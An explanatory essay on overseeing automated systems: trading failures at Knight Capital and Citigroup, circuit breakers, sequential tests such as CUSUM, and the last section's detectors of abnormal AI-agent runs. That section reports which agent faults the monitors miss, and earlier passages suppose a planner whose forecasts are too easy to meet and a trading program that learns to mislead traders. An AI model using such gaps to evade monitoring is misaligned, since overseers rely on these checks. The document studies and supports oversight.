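Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the disaster to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

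Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

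On the day, events unfolded as follows, in New York time:

- **8:01.** A Knight system started sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived.
- **9:30.** The market opened. Orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to exchanges without counting what it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades.
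- **The next 45 minutes.** Technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.
- **About 10:15.** Knight stopped sending the orders.

SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short, so it would have to buy those shares back. It lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

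A check on the router's output could have caught the error almost immediately. For every customer order, the router should satisfy

shares already traded + shares in open orders ≤ shares the customer ordered.

According to the SEC, one of the controls Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison checks an invariant and requires no knowledge of Power Peg.

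Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the position was building up, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have acted within seconds. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

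Reverting to the previous version is a reasonable first response to faulty software if that version worked, but Knight's previous version contained the fault. The staff would have needed a correct diagnosis to know this, but not to disconnect SMARS from the market. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which Knight's staff did not have that morning.

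Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards against that particular mistake but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders no matter which of its systems sent them. It agreed to pay $12 million over the events of August 2012, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

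### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators investigated, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the times. A tool for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

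One field on the screen should have revealed the mistake, but its price feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned *hard* limits, which a trader cannot override. The rest concerned *soft* limits, and the trader overrode all of these warnings at once. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning about the total value of the basket was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price feed, that warning showed only that the system could not find the value. A last window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

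The basket passed through several more controls before the trader cancelled it:

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard limits blocked orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected orders on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

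Citigroup actually sold $1.4 billion of shares. The algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, which helped keep the total down. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Within six seconds, the trading system generated 284 alerts for monitoring staff about orders above $25 million. The team that normally handled these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. That desk did not escalate the alerts. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and consulted newswires to find out why, without realising that the cause might be an order from their own firm.

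At 09:07, the trader looked at a risk report, expecting a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing rapidly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. A separate risk team, whose system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have shown, did not e-mail the desk until 09:31. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

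A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. That is about 70 times what the London trader meant to sell, so it would rarely block an intended basket, but the mistaken basket was over 100 times the limit. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket. The $444 billion was spread over 349 orders, an average of about $1.3 billion each, and most of them passed.

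Citigroup introduced the $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the incident. But if the trader had entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would still have been well below the limit. A limit high enough to allow unusual but legitimate trades will also allow moderate mistakes.

### Keeping the limits effective

Knight's e-mails and Citigroup's pop-up window both contained useful information, but somebody had to read it and act. The controls that did most to limit the damage at Citigroup worked automatically. RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional cases. The risk team has to verify the order and a designated person has to authorise it, so the trader cannot just click past the block.

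A limit should also fail safely, by blocking any order whose size it cannot calculate until someone has determined the size. Citigroup's soft limit on the whole basket was $100 million, low enough to catch the error, but the warning contained no total because the price was missing.

Limits can also become less effective over time, and they give little protection if the people they are meant to restrain can change them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a certain percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident in 2022. During the incident, this control suspended only eight orders. The PRA also found that some traders at the firm had changed a control on maximum order value 985 times in about a year without the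 required approval.

Blocking an order can do harm if the order is part of a larger plan. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two orders should have cancelled each other out, but the exchange rejected both because they exceeded its €20 million size limit. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares' worth in time for the close. Without the matching sale, the purchase drove up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring system did not show that the two orders belonged together. An overseer who blocks one step of a plan they don't understand may likewise not know which other steps to block with it.

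### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

An exchange can step in without knowing which firm is at fault, or whether any firm is. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets.

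At 2:32 p.m., with markets already volatile, a large fund started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund's algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when others traded more. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing with slower traders for the few remaining buyers.

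By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Outstanding buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The regulators' staff published their explanation almost five months later.

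The five-second pause did not stop the fund's selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm carried on until 2:51, but by then it was selling into a rising market. During the pause, nobody could trade ahead of anyone else. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a separate CME safeguard against very fast price moves and explains that customers can still enter, change and cancel orders during that kind of pause. This gives buyers a chance to return before the next trade sets a new price.

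The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, though one episode cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without it. It worked because the main problem was a temporary shortage of buyers. If a war had just broken out, share prices might have had good reason to fall, and they would probably have kept falling after the five-second pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

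The pause also covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Two weeks later, Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, told a Senate committee that the SEC and the exchanges were preparing pauses for individual shares.

In 2013, a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace those pauses. During most of the day, it prevents shares in most large US companies from trading more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

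Circuit breakers cover the whole market. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists declines of 7%, 13% and 20% as the daytime thresholds for its share-index futures. According to Newsquawk's *US equity market circuit breakers* (2025), the first two normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends it for the day. Overnight, when fewer people are trading, CME pauses a market for two minutes if it moves by more than 3.5% within an hour.

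### Trading systems that learn

RTS 6 does not mention artificial intelligence. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national regulators on how to supervise algorithmic trading, including trading that uses AI. The briefing indicates what regulators will look for, but it is not binding.

A learning system can change after the firm has tested it. European firms must test an algorithm before they use it and again after any material change. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes' account of the briefing, notes that many small changes may together amount to a material one. A firm that retrains its system every night and compares each version only with the previous day's might never see a large change, even if the system no longer resembles the version the firm tested. The firm should compare each new version with the last one it tested fully.

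ESMA also expects firms to account for the particular risks of neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI when they set limits. An alert based on how many orders a system usually sends may stop being useful once its behaviour changes, whereas a maximum order size needs no adjustment just because the system has learned a new strategy. Where possible, ESMA wants hard limits written into the code so that no order can exceed them.

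RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. ESMA thinks this should include how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This is a much weaker requirement than being able to explain each trade, so a firm could meet it while using strategies that nobody there can follow in detail.

### Losses that stay under every limit

A strategy can obey all these limits and still be illegal. For example, a program that has learned to make money by misleading other traders might place only small orders at normal prices. RTS 6 therefore requires a separate system to search a firm's trading for signs of market manipulation. This system can work more slowly than the other controls, sending alerts at the start of the next trading day, because manipulation often shows up only in a pattern of many orders.

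A strategy that loses money slowly is harder to catch. Suppose a firm stops any strategy that loses $1 million in a day. A strategy that loses an average of $40,000 a day may never reach that limit, but over a year of 250 trading days it will cost the firm about $10 million. Lowering the limit to $40,000 would also stop good strategies. If a strategy earns an average of $40,000 a day, or $10 million a year, and its daily results have a standard deviation of $300,000, it will still lose more than $40,000 on about two days in five. To tell the two strategies apart, the firm has to compare their results over many days with what it expected.

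## Testing results against the forecast

Results can count against a plan only if the forecast states how much they should vary. The bakery's van reached the depot 15 minutes later than the program had predicted. This was an ordinary delay if arrival times typically differ from the forecast by 15 minutes, but if they typically differ by three minutes, something has almost certainly gone wrong. The overseer should therefore get an expected value and a *standard deviation*, which measures how far results typically lie from the expected value, before the plan starts.

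A planner's forecasts, like its own milestones, can be too easy to meet. This happens when the margins are too wide, which the overseer can check by comparing earlier forecasts with their results. If the planner gives ranges that should contain the result 90% of the time, about 90 of its last 100 results should lie inside them. If all 100 do, the ranges are almost certainly too wide.

### Wald's sequential test

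The trading firm has to tell a strategy that earns an average of $40,000 a day from one that loses $40,000 a day, when daily results have a standard deviation of $300,000. Suppose it picks a date in advance and looks only at the total profit on that date. To have a 5% chance of stopping the good strategy and an 80% chance of stopping the bad one, it must wait

(2.49 × 300,000 / 80,000)² ≈ 87 trading days.

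Here 80,000 is the difference between the two averages, and 2.49 is the sum of 1.645 and 0.842, the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 80% on a normal distribution.

The statistician Abraham Wald found a faster method in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each result x, the overseer adds

log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)]

to a running total L. Here p₀(x) is how probable the result is if the plan works, p₁(x) is how probable it is if the plan is failing, and log is the natural logarithm. If α is the acceptable chance of stopping a good plan and β the acceptable chance of missing a bad one, the rule is:

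- Stop the plan if L ≥ log[(1 − β)/α].
- Accept the plan if L ≤ log[β/(1 − α)].
- Otherwise wait for the next result.

For the trading firm, this only requires tracking total profit. With the same error rates as before, the firm should stop the strategy once it has lost about $3.1 million in total and accept it once it has made about $1.75 million. On average, this takes about 54 days if the strategy is bad and 38 if it is good, instead of 87.

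Wald's test assumes that the strategy was either good or bad all along. If the firm kept the total running, a strategy that earned $5 million and then stopped working would have to lose $8.1 million before the total reached the limit.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, prevents a plan from building up credit in this way. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in the 1950s. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the rule as

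Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log [p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)]),

with an alarm as soon as Sₙ reaches a threshold. While the plan works, the logarithm is negative on average, so S keeps returning to zero. After the plan fails, the logarithm is positive on average and S climbs.

If results follow a normal distribution, the overseer can work in ordinary units:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + shortfall − k),

where the shortfall is the forecast minus the result, and k is half the drop that the overseer wants to detect. Suppose the program forecasts that a new oven schedule will earn £340 a day, with a standard deviation of £20. The manager wants to detect a drop of £20, so k is £10, and sets the threshold at £80. After day 6, an oven starts to lose heat and the true average falls to £320.

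| Day | Profit | Shortfall | Shortfall − 10 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 352 | −12 | −22 | 0 |
| 2 | 331 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 318 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 345 | −5 | −15 | 0 |
| 5 | 361 | −21 | −31 | 0 |
| 6 | 335 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 7 | 322 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 309 | 31 | 21 | 29 |
| 9 | 328 | 12 | 2 | 31 |
| 10 | 338 | 2 | −8 | 23 |
| 11 | 301 | 39 | 29 | 52 |
| 12 | 316 | 24 | 14 | 66 |
| 13 | 312 | 28 | 18 | 84 |

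The alarm goes off on day 13, the seventh day of the fault. No single day was as much as £40 below the forecast, so a daily limit of two standard deviations would have missed it. The last zero, on day 6, gives the manager a rough idea of when the fault started.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews the work of the mathematician Gary Lorden, who proposed judging such rules by their average delay in the worst case. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, by this standard, no rule with equally rare false alarms is faster than CUSUM. The proof assumes that the overseer knows how results behave before and after the failure. If the oven fault costs only £10 a day, the same settings take about 27 days to detect it. Some learned detectors used on AI agents apply the same sum to a model's scores.

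### How noise sets the delay

With these settings, the manager can expect a false alarm about once in 340 working days and an average delay of about eight days when profit drops by £20. When false alarms are very rare, the average delay is roughly

log γ / D, with D = (drop)² / (2 × standard deviation²) for normal results,

where γ is the average time between false alarms. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of days to the delay. Noise is more expensive, since doubling the standard deviation divides D by four. If the bakery's profits varied by £40 a day instead of £20, and the manager still wanted only one false alarm in 340 days, the average delay would rise from eight days to about 23.

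Investors measure the strength of a strategy relative to its noise by the *Sharpe ratio*, its yearly mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. "Excess" means above what a safe investment would have paid. The strategy that earns $40,000 a day has a ratio of about 2.1. Over T years, the mean of a strategy's total return grows in proportion to T but the standard deviation only to √T, so the total lies S√T standard deviations above zero on average. To tell a true ratio S from zero, with 5% false alarms and 80% power, S√T has to be about 2.49, which gives

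T = (2.49/S)² years.

That is about 25 years for a ratio of 0.5, 6.2 years for 1, 1.5 years for 2 and 0.7 years for 3. Recording profits every minute instead of every day does not shorten the wait, because splitting the year more finely doesn't change its total return or its noise.

Yashchin and two co-authors reported that CUSUM could detect a fund manager who merely matched the market in 40 months, whereas people often claim that it takes 40 years to determine whether a manager beats the market. Part of that speed comes from accepting more false alarms. If good managers have a ratio of 0.5 relative to the market, a CUSUM this fast will raise a false alarm on each of them about every seven years. This may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look. Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a version that adds comparisons with similar funds and tests of how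 well the manager picks shares.

### Looking as often as one likes

The 87-day test is valid only if the firm checks the results once. Someone who applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced dates, and stops at the first bad result, will reject a correct forecast about 19% of the time, and that rate approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, survey tests that avoid this problem. The overseer imagines starting with £1 and betting against the forecast at odds that would be fair if the forecast were right. Call the money after t bets Mₜ. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that if the forecast is right,

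P(Mₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

So if the £1 ever grows to £20, the overseer can reject the forecast with at most a 5% risk of error, no matter how often they have looked.

Suppose the scheduling program forecasts that 10% of deliveries will be late, and the manager suspects that the true figure is 30%. Each late delivery multiplies the manager's imaginary money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each on-time delivery multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the forecast is right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. Four late deliveries among the first nine turn £1 into £23, which is enough to reject the forecast. If 30% of deliveries really are late, rejecting the forecast takes about twenty deliveries on average. If 20% are late, it takes well over a hundred, because the manager bet on 30%.

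The imaginary money shrinks while a plan is going well, so if the plan fails late, those losses must be won back before the failure is detected, a delay that Wald's test also has. *E-detectors* (2022) adapts the method to sudden changes without assuming that results follow a normal distribution.

### Drawdown limits

Investment firms often use a simpler rule and stop a strategy when its *drawdown*, the fall from its highest point so far, becomes too large. The drawdown after day n is

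Dₙ = max(0, Dₙ₋₁ − profitₙ),

which is CUSUM with a forecast of zero and k = 0. A drawdown limit is therefore well suited to detecting a strategy whose average gain has turned into an equal average loss. For the $40,000-a-day strategy, a limit of $3.8 million would cause a false alarm about once in four years. It would take about 76 days to catch an average loss of $40,000 a day, but about 190 days to catch a strategy that had merely stopped earning.

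Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, ask how large a loss a firm should tolerate before it stops a portfolio manager. With average daily profit μ and standard deviation σ, the total after t days will be above

μt − zσ√t

with 95% probability if z is 1.645. This lower bound falls at first, because √t grows faster than t early on. It reaches its lowest point, a loss of (zσ)²/4μ, after (zσ/2μ)² days and returns to zero after (zσ/μ)² days, four times as long. The recovery therefore takes three times as long as the fall, which is why they call it the "triple penance rule". For the $40,000-a-day strategy, the largest loss on this bound is about $1.5 million, after 38 days, and the bound returns to zero after 152 days.

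The 95% applies to each date separately. If the firm stops each strategy on the first day its loss reaches $1.5 million, the firm will eventually stop more than a fifth of good strategies. By Ville's inequality, a limit of about $3.4 million would keep that share below 5% with daily checks.

Bailey and López de Prado are more concerned about *serial correlation*, the tendency of bad months to follow bad months. They found that calculations that ignore it can understate a hedge fund's potential losses by as much as 70%. They estimate that some funds may be firing over three times as many skilled managers as they intend to. According to CAIA, recovery in their hedge-fund data could also be much quicker than the rule suggests, taking 1.6 times as long as the fall.

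The length of a drawdown can be as informative as its depth. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, argue that investors should lower their estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio when a drawdown is too deep or too long. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, checked the 2017 paper's formulas by simulation. If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has run for ten years, there is only a 5% chance that it is currently more than 1.5 yearly standard deviations below its peak, and a 5% chance that its last peak was more than 2.1 years ago. But long stretches without a new high are normal. In Landolfi's simulations of three-year runs with a ratio of 1, the longest stretch typically lasted about ten months, and in one run out of ten it lasted over 21 months.

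### Forecasts picked from many backtests

All these tests compare results with a forecast, and the forecast may have been too high from the start. A *backtest* runs a trading rule on past prices to see what it would have earned. If someone tests 100 worthless rules on five years of data, the luckiest will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average. With a million rules, the figure rises to about 2.2. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) discusses this problem.

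An AI planner that searches through millions of plans and reports the one with the highest predicted profit has the same problem, even if it reports its prediction honestly. The result will tend to fall short of the forecast even when nothing has changed since the plan began. An alarm then shows that the forecast was wrong, but the plan may still be better than the alternatives.

The overseer should therefore ask how many plans the planner tried. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, teaches a "deflated" Sharpe ratio that corrects for the number of attempts. A more direct solution is to base the forecast on data the planner did not use in its search. Rej and colleagues likewise recommend comparing a live strategy's performance with the best estimate of its Sharpe ratio on new data, with and without trading costs.

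### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost more than seemed possible under their models. Most bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts so that the market's overall direction would not matter. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day would be too rare to expect in the lifetime of the universe. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) quotes a commentator's simpler explanation, that Goldman's models were wrong.

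The funds kept their strategies secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple one. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. In 2006, its daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52%. Many funds invested borrowed money, so Khandani and Lo also calculated the returns with total positions eight times a fund's own capital. The last column shows what would have happened to $100 million.

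| Date | Return | Return with borrowing | Value at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95m |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $85m |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $75m |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93m |

The loss over the first three days was 7.6 standard deviations, so any of the tests above would have raised an alarm. The alarm would have correctly indicated that the forecast's model of daily returns was wrong, but it could not have shown whether the strategy had stopped working. Khandani and Lo think it had not. They hypothesize that a large fund had to sell a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, which moved prices against everyone with the same positions. Other funds then cut their own positions to limit their risk, which caused further losses.

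A fund that sold everything on Thursday evening would have ended the week with $75 million instead of $93 million, even before counting the cost of selling. Stopping this kind of strategy means selling its holdings, which a kill switch does not do.

The rebound does not mean that the funds should have held on. Nobody knew on Thursday evening that prices would recover, and another three days like the last three would have cost the funds another quarter of what remained. Lenders also forced some funds to reduce their positions. Khandani and Lo called their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' trades. In a follow-up using records of share transactions, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that the disruption had begun in July and lasted until the end of the year. A simulated strategy of very fast trading was profitable before and after the August week, which again suggests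 a temporary shock.

Evidence from outside a fund's own results could have helped distinguish the two explanations. The broad US share index rose on the Tuesday and the Wednesday, and almost all the losses were at funds with similar methods. This suggested that somebody was selling, but it didn't show how much they still had to sell.

Selling was also expensive in later crises. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) calculates that investors who cut their shares from 70% to 30% of a portfolio during the crashes of 2008 or 2020 were 25 to 30 percentage points worse off after twelve months. In 2022, when prices recovered more slowly, the cost was under 9 points. Prices recovered in all three cases, so these cases cannot show how often selling would have been right.

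### Removing luck from poker results

An overseer can sometimes detect failure sooner by removing known luck from the results. This is especially useful in poker, where the cards players are dealt obscure how well they play. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico over seven days. They beat it by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

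Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, found a way to get much more out of each hand. The method starts with a rough estimate of how good each position is for the player. For every chance event, such as the dealing of a card, it adds a correction:

corrected result = chips won + sum of (average estimate over all possible outcomes − estimate for the actual outcome).

Suppose one card in four would help a player. The estimate is +30 chips if the player gets a good card and −10 if not, so the average over all cards is 0. If the player gets a good card and wins 35 chips, the corrected result is 35 − 30 = 5. If the player gets a bad card and loses 8, the corrected result is −8 + 10 = 2. The correction reduces the gap between the two results from 43 chips to 3.

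The correction is −30 a quarter of the time and +10 otherwise, which averages zero. It would still average zero if the estimates were badly wrong, because the method subtracts the estimates' average. Poor estimates therefore remove less luck but do not favour either player. Burch and colleagues also point out that a player can't look better by changing their play to suit the method.

Good poker players make some choices at random so that opponents cannot predict them. If the overseer knows the probabilities a program uses, AIVAT can correct for these choices in the same way. It also averages over the other cards the program might have held, because the opponent could not see them and would have acted the same.

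In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands. An earlier method that corrected only for the deal of the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%. AIVAT did about as well when the opponent was much stronger than the player whose games had supplied the estimates.

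The method can reverse the apparent result. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) recall that the poker program Pluribus lost chips overall in a 10,000-hand experiment against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it was the better player.

Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse the method. By choosing the estimates after seeing the hands, they could make all 14 players appear to win about two big blinds (the larger of poker's compulsory bets) per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With different estimates, they could make Pluribus look like either a clear winner or a clear loser. The overseer therefore has to fix the estimates before the results come in. Giving less weight to results that depended on uncertain estimates reduced the number of hands needed by up to another 43%, though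 this may introduce some bias.

The same correction works outside poker if somebody knows the odds. Suppose rain costs the bakery about £25 in profit, and the weather service gave a 40% chance of rain. The manager adds £15 to the day's profit if it rains and subtracts £10 if it doesn't, so the adjustments average zero. If every day has the same chance of rain, the correction lowers the standard deviation of daily profit from £20 to about £16 and the average delay in detecting the oven fault from eight days to six, with no increase in false alarms.

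If the true chance of rain is not 40%, the correction will make the plan look better or worse than it is. The manager can check a weather service's probabilities against its long record. The funds of August 2007 had no such record for the chance that a large competitor would suddenly have to sell.

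## Detecting abnormal behaviour in AI agents

Many AI agents give the overseer no forecast to test. An agent that handles a customer's airline booking chooses its steps as it goes, and its only visible result may be a polite message at the end. The overseer can still record which tools the agent calls, what they return and how long each step takes. Software can learn from these records what a normal run looks like and flag runs that look different.

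### Learning what is normal

A simple detector needs only records of runs that succeeded. For each measured quantity, it calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over those runs. A new run with measurements x₁, …, x_d then gets the score

√[(z₁² + … + z_d²) / d], where zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

The score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the run differs from normal. The overseer can set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the successful runs exceed it. This requires no examples of failure, which is useful because failures may be rare and the next one may be a new kind.

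Suppose the bakery's detector, trained on ordinary deliveries, scores two plans. One sends the van north to the depot and succeeds. The other leaves the cake in the sun at the loading bay.

| | Ordinary deliveries | Depot plan | Loading-bay plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest stop | 6 ± 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Greatest distance from the hotel | 5 ± 1 km | 12 km | 5 km |
| Score | | 5.5 | 0.2 |

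The detector flags the depot plan, which is good, and passes the loading bay plan, which is bad. A thermometer in the box would help it catch the problem at the loading bay, but no extra measurement would make the depot plan look ordinary. The most useful plans may be the ones that differ most from the record.

### Detectors that learn from known solutions

Some detectors treat a run as normal only if it resembles earlier runs. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) defines a run as normal if its tool calls follow patterns seen before and their content makes sense. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent at a clinic looks up a patient's symptoms and then chooses departments. The system learns from logs which tools must come first and which can swap places. It accepts orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, but raises an alarm if the agent chooses a department before looking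 up the symptoms.

The system's best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.97 and 0.94 in two simulations, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. In a security exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had tampered with the sequence of steps. A new order of steps counts as abnormal even if it works better. This definition is sensible for a clinic with a fixed procedure, but it left the tests with no category for a successful run of an unfamiliar kind.

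*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a neural network on 5,752 good plans to learn which plans suit which tasks and how steps normally follow one another. GPT-5 made bad plans for testing by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. For example, it added "Search for new applications to download" to a plan for a customer's phone contract. The network caught 91% of the altered plans, and 94% of its alarms were correct.

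Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections of failed runs, and it caught 86% and 92% of them. Those collections contained no successful runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The good plans in the main test came from the same two sources as the training plans, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector handles unfamiliar good plans. Precision fell on plans with more than ten steps, because the network reproduced long plans poorly even when they were valid.

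*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses altered runs for training as well as testing. Its dataset contains over 60,000 runs, half of them expert solutions and half altered versions. A small language model learned to decide whether a run was abnormal and to identify the first wrong step. Its F1 score was 82%, and it correctly identified both the step and what was wrong there 54% of the time. Before training, the same model scored 70% and 6%.

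About a third of the altered runs still reached the goal, but with a pointless loop or detour, and the model learned to classify these as abnormal too. That helps an overseer who wants to save computing time, but it may also train the model to flag plans like the one that sent the van north.

In one experiment, researchers trained a detector without household-robot tasks and then tested it on them. It detected abnormal runs almost as well as a model trained on those tasks, although it was worse at identifying which step went wrong. This is encouraging because the detector had not seen successful household runs before. But those runs were expert demonstrations, so the experiment did not test how the detector handles unfamiliar ways of doing a task.

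### Signs of trouble that many plans share

A detector could instead look for behaviour that suggests trouble under almost any plan. An agent that keeps sending the same request to the same tool is probably stuck, whatever it is trying to do. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) studied this approach with 2,823 recorded runs from four language models.

Dubey's main detector uses a small neural network, trained on healthy runs, to predict the next step's measurements. These include features of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, errors, and response times. The detector measures how far each prediction is off in standard deviations and adds up these prediction errors with CUSUM. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

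To test it, Dubey introduced faults at known points. Detection varied widely between nine sets of runs by real agents:

| Fault | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to another | 17–100% |
| The agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of the five sets with this fault |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

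The detector did worst when the agent kept behaving normally despite having bad information. Extra checks on the content of tool results raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%. A wrong but plausible number was still undetectable without another source to compare it with.

Dubey also applied a detector trained on one model, Qwen, to another, Llama, which was doing the same tasks with the same tools. The detector flagged 75% of Llama's healthy runs, which were of a kind it had not been trained on. It ranked a failed run as more abnormal than a healthy one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on Llama's own healthy runs, it did so 88.5% of the time.

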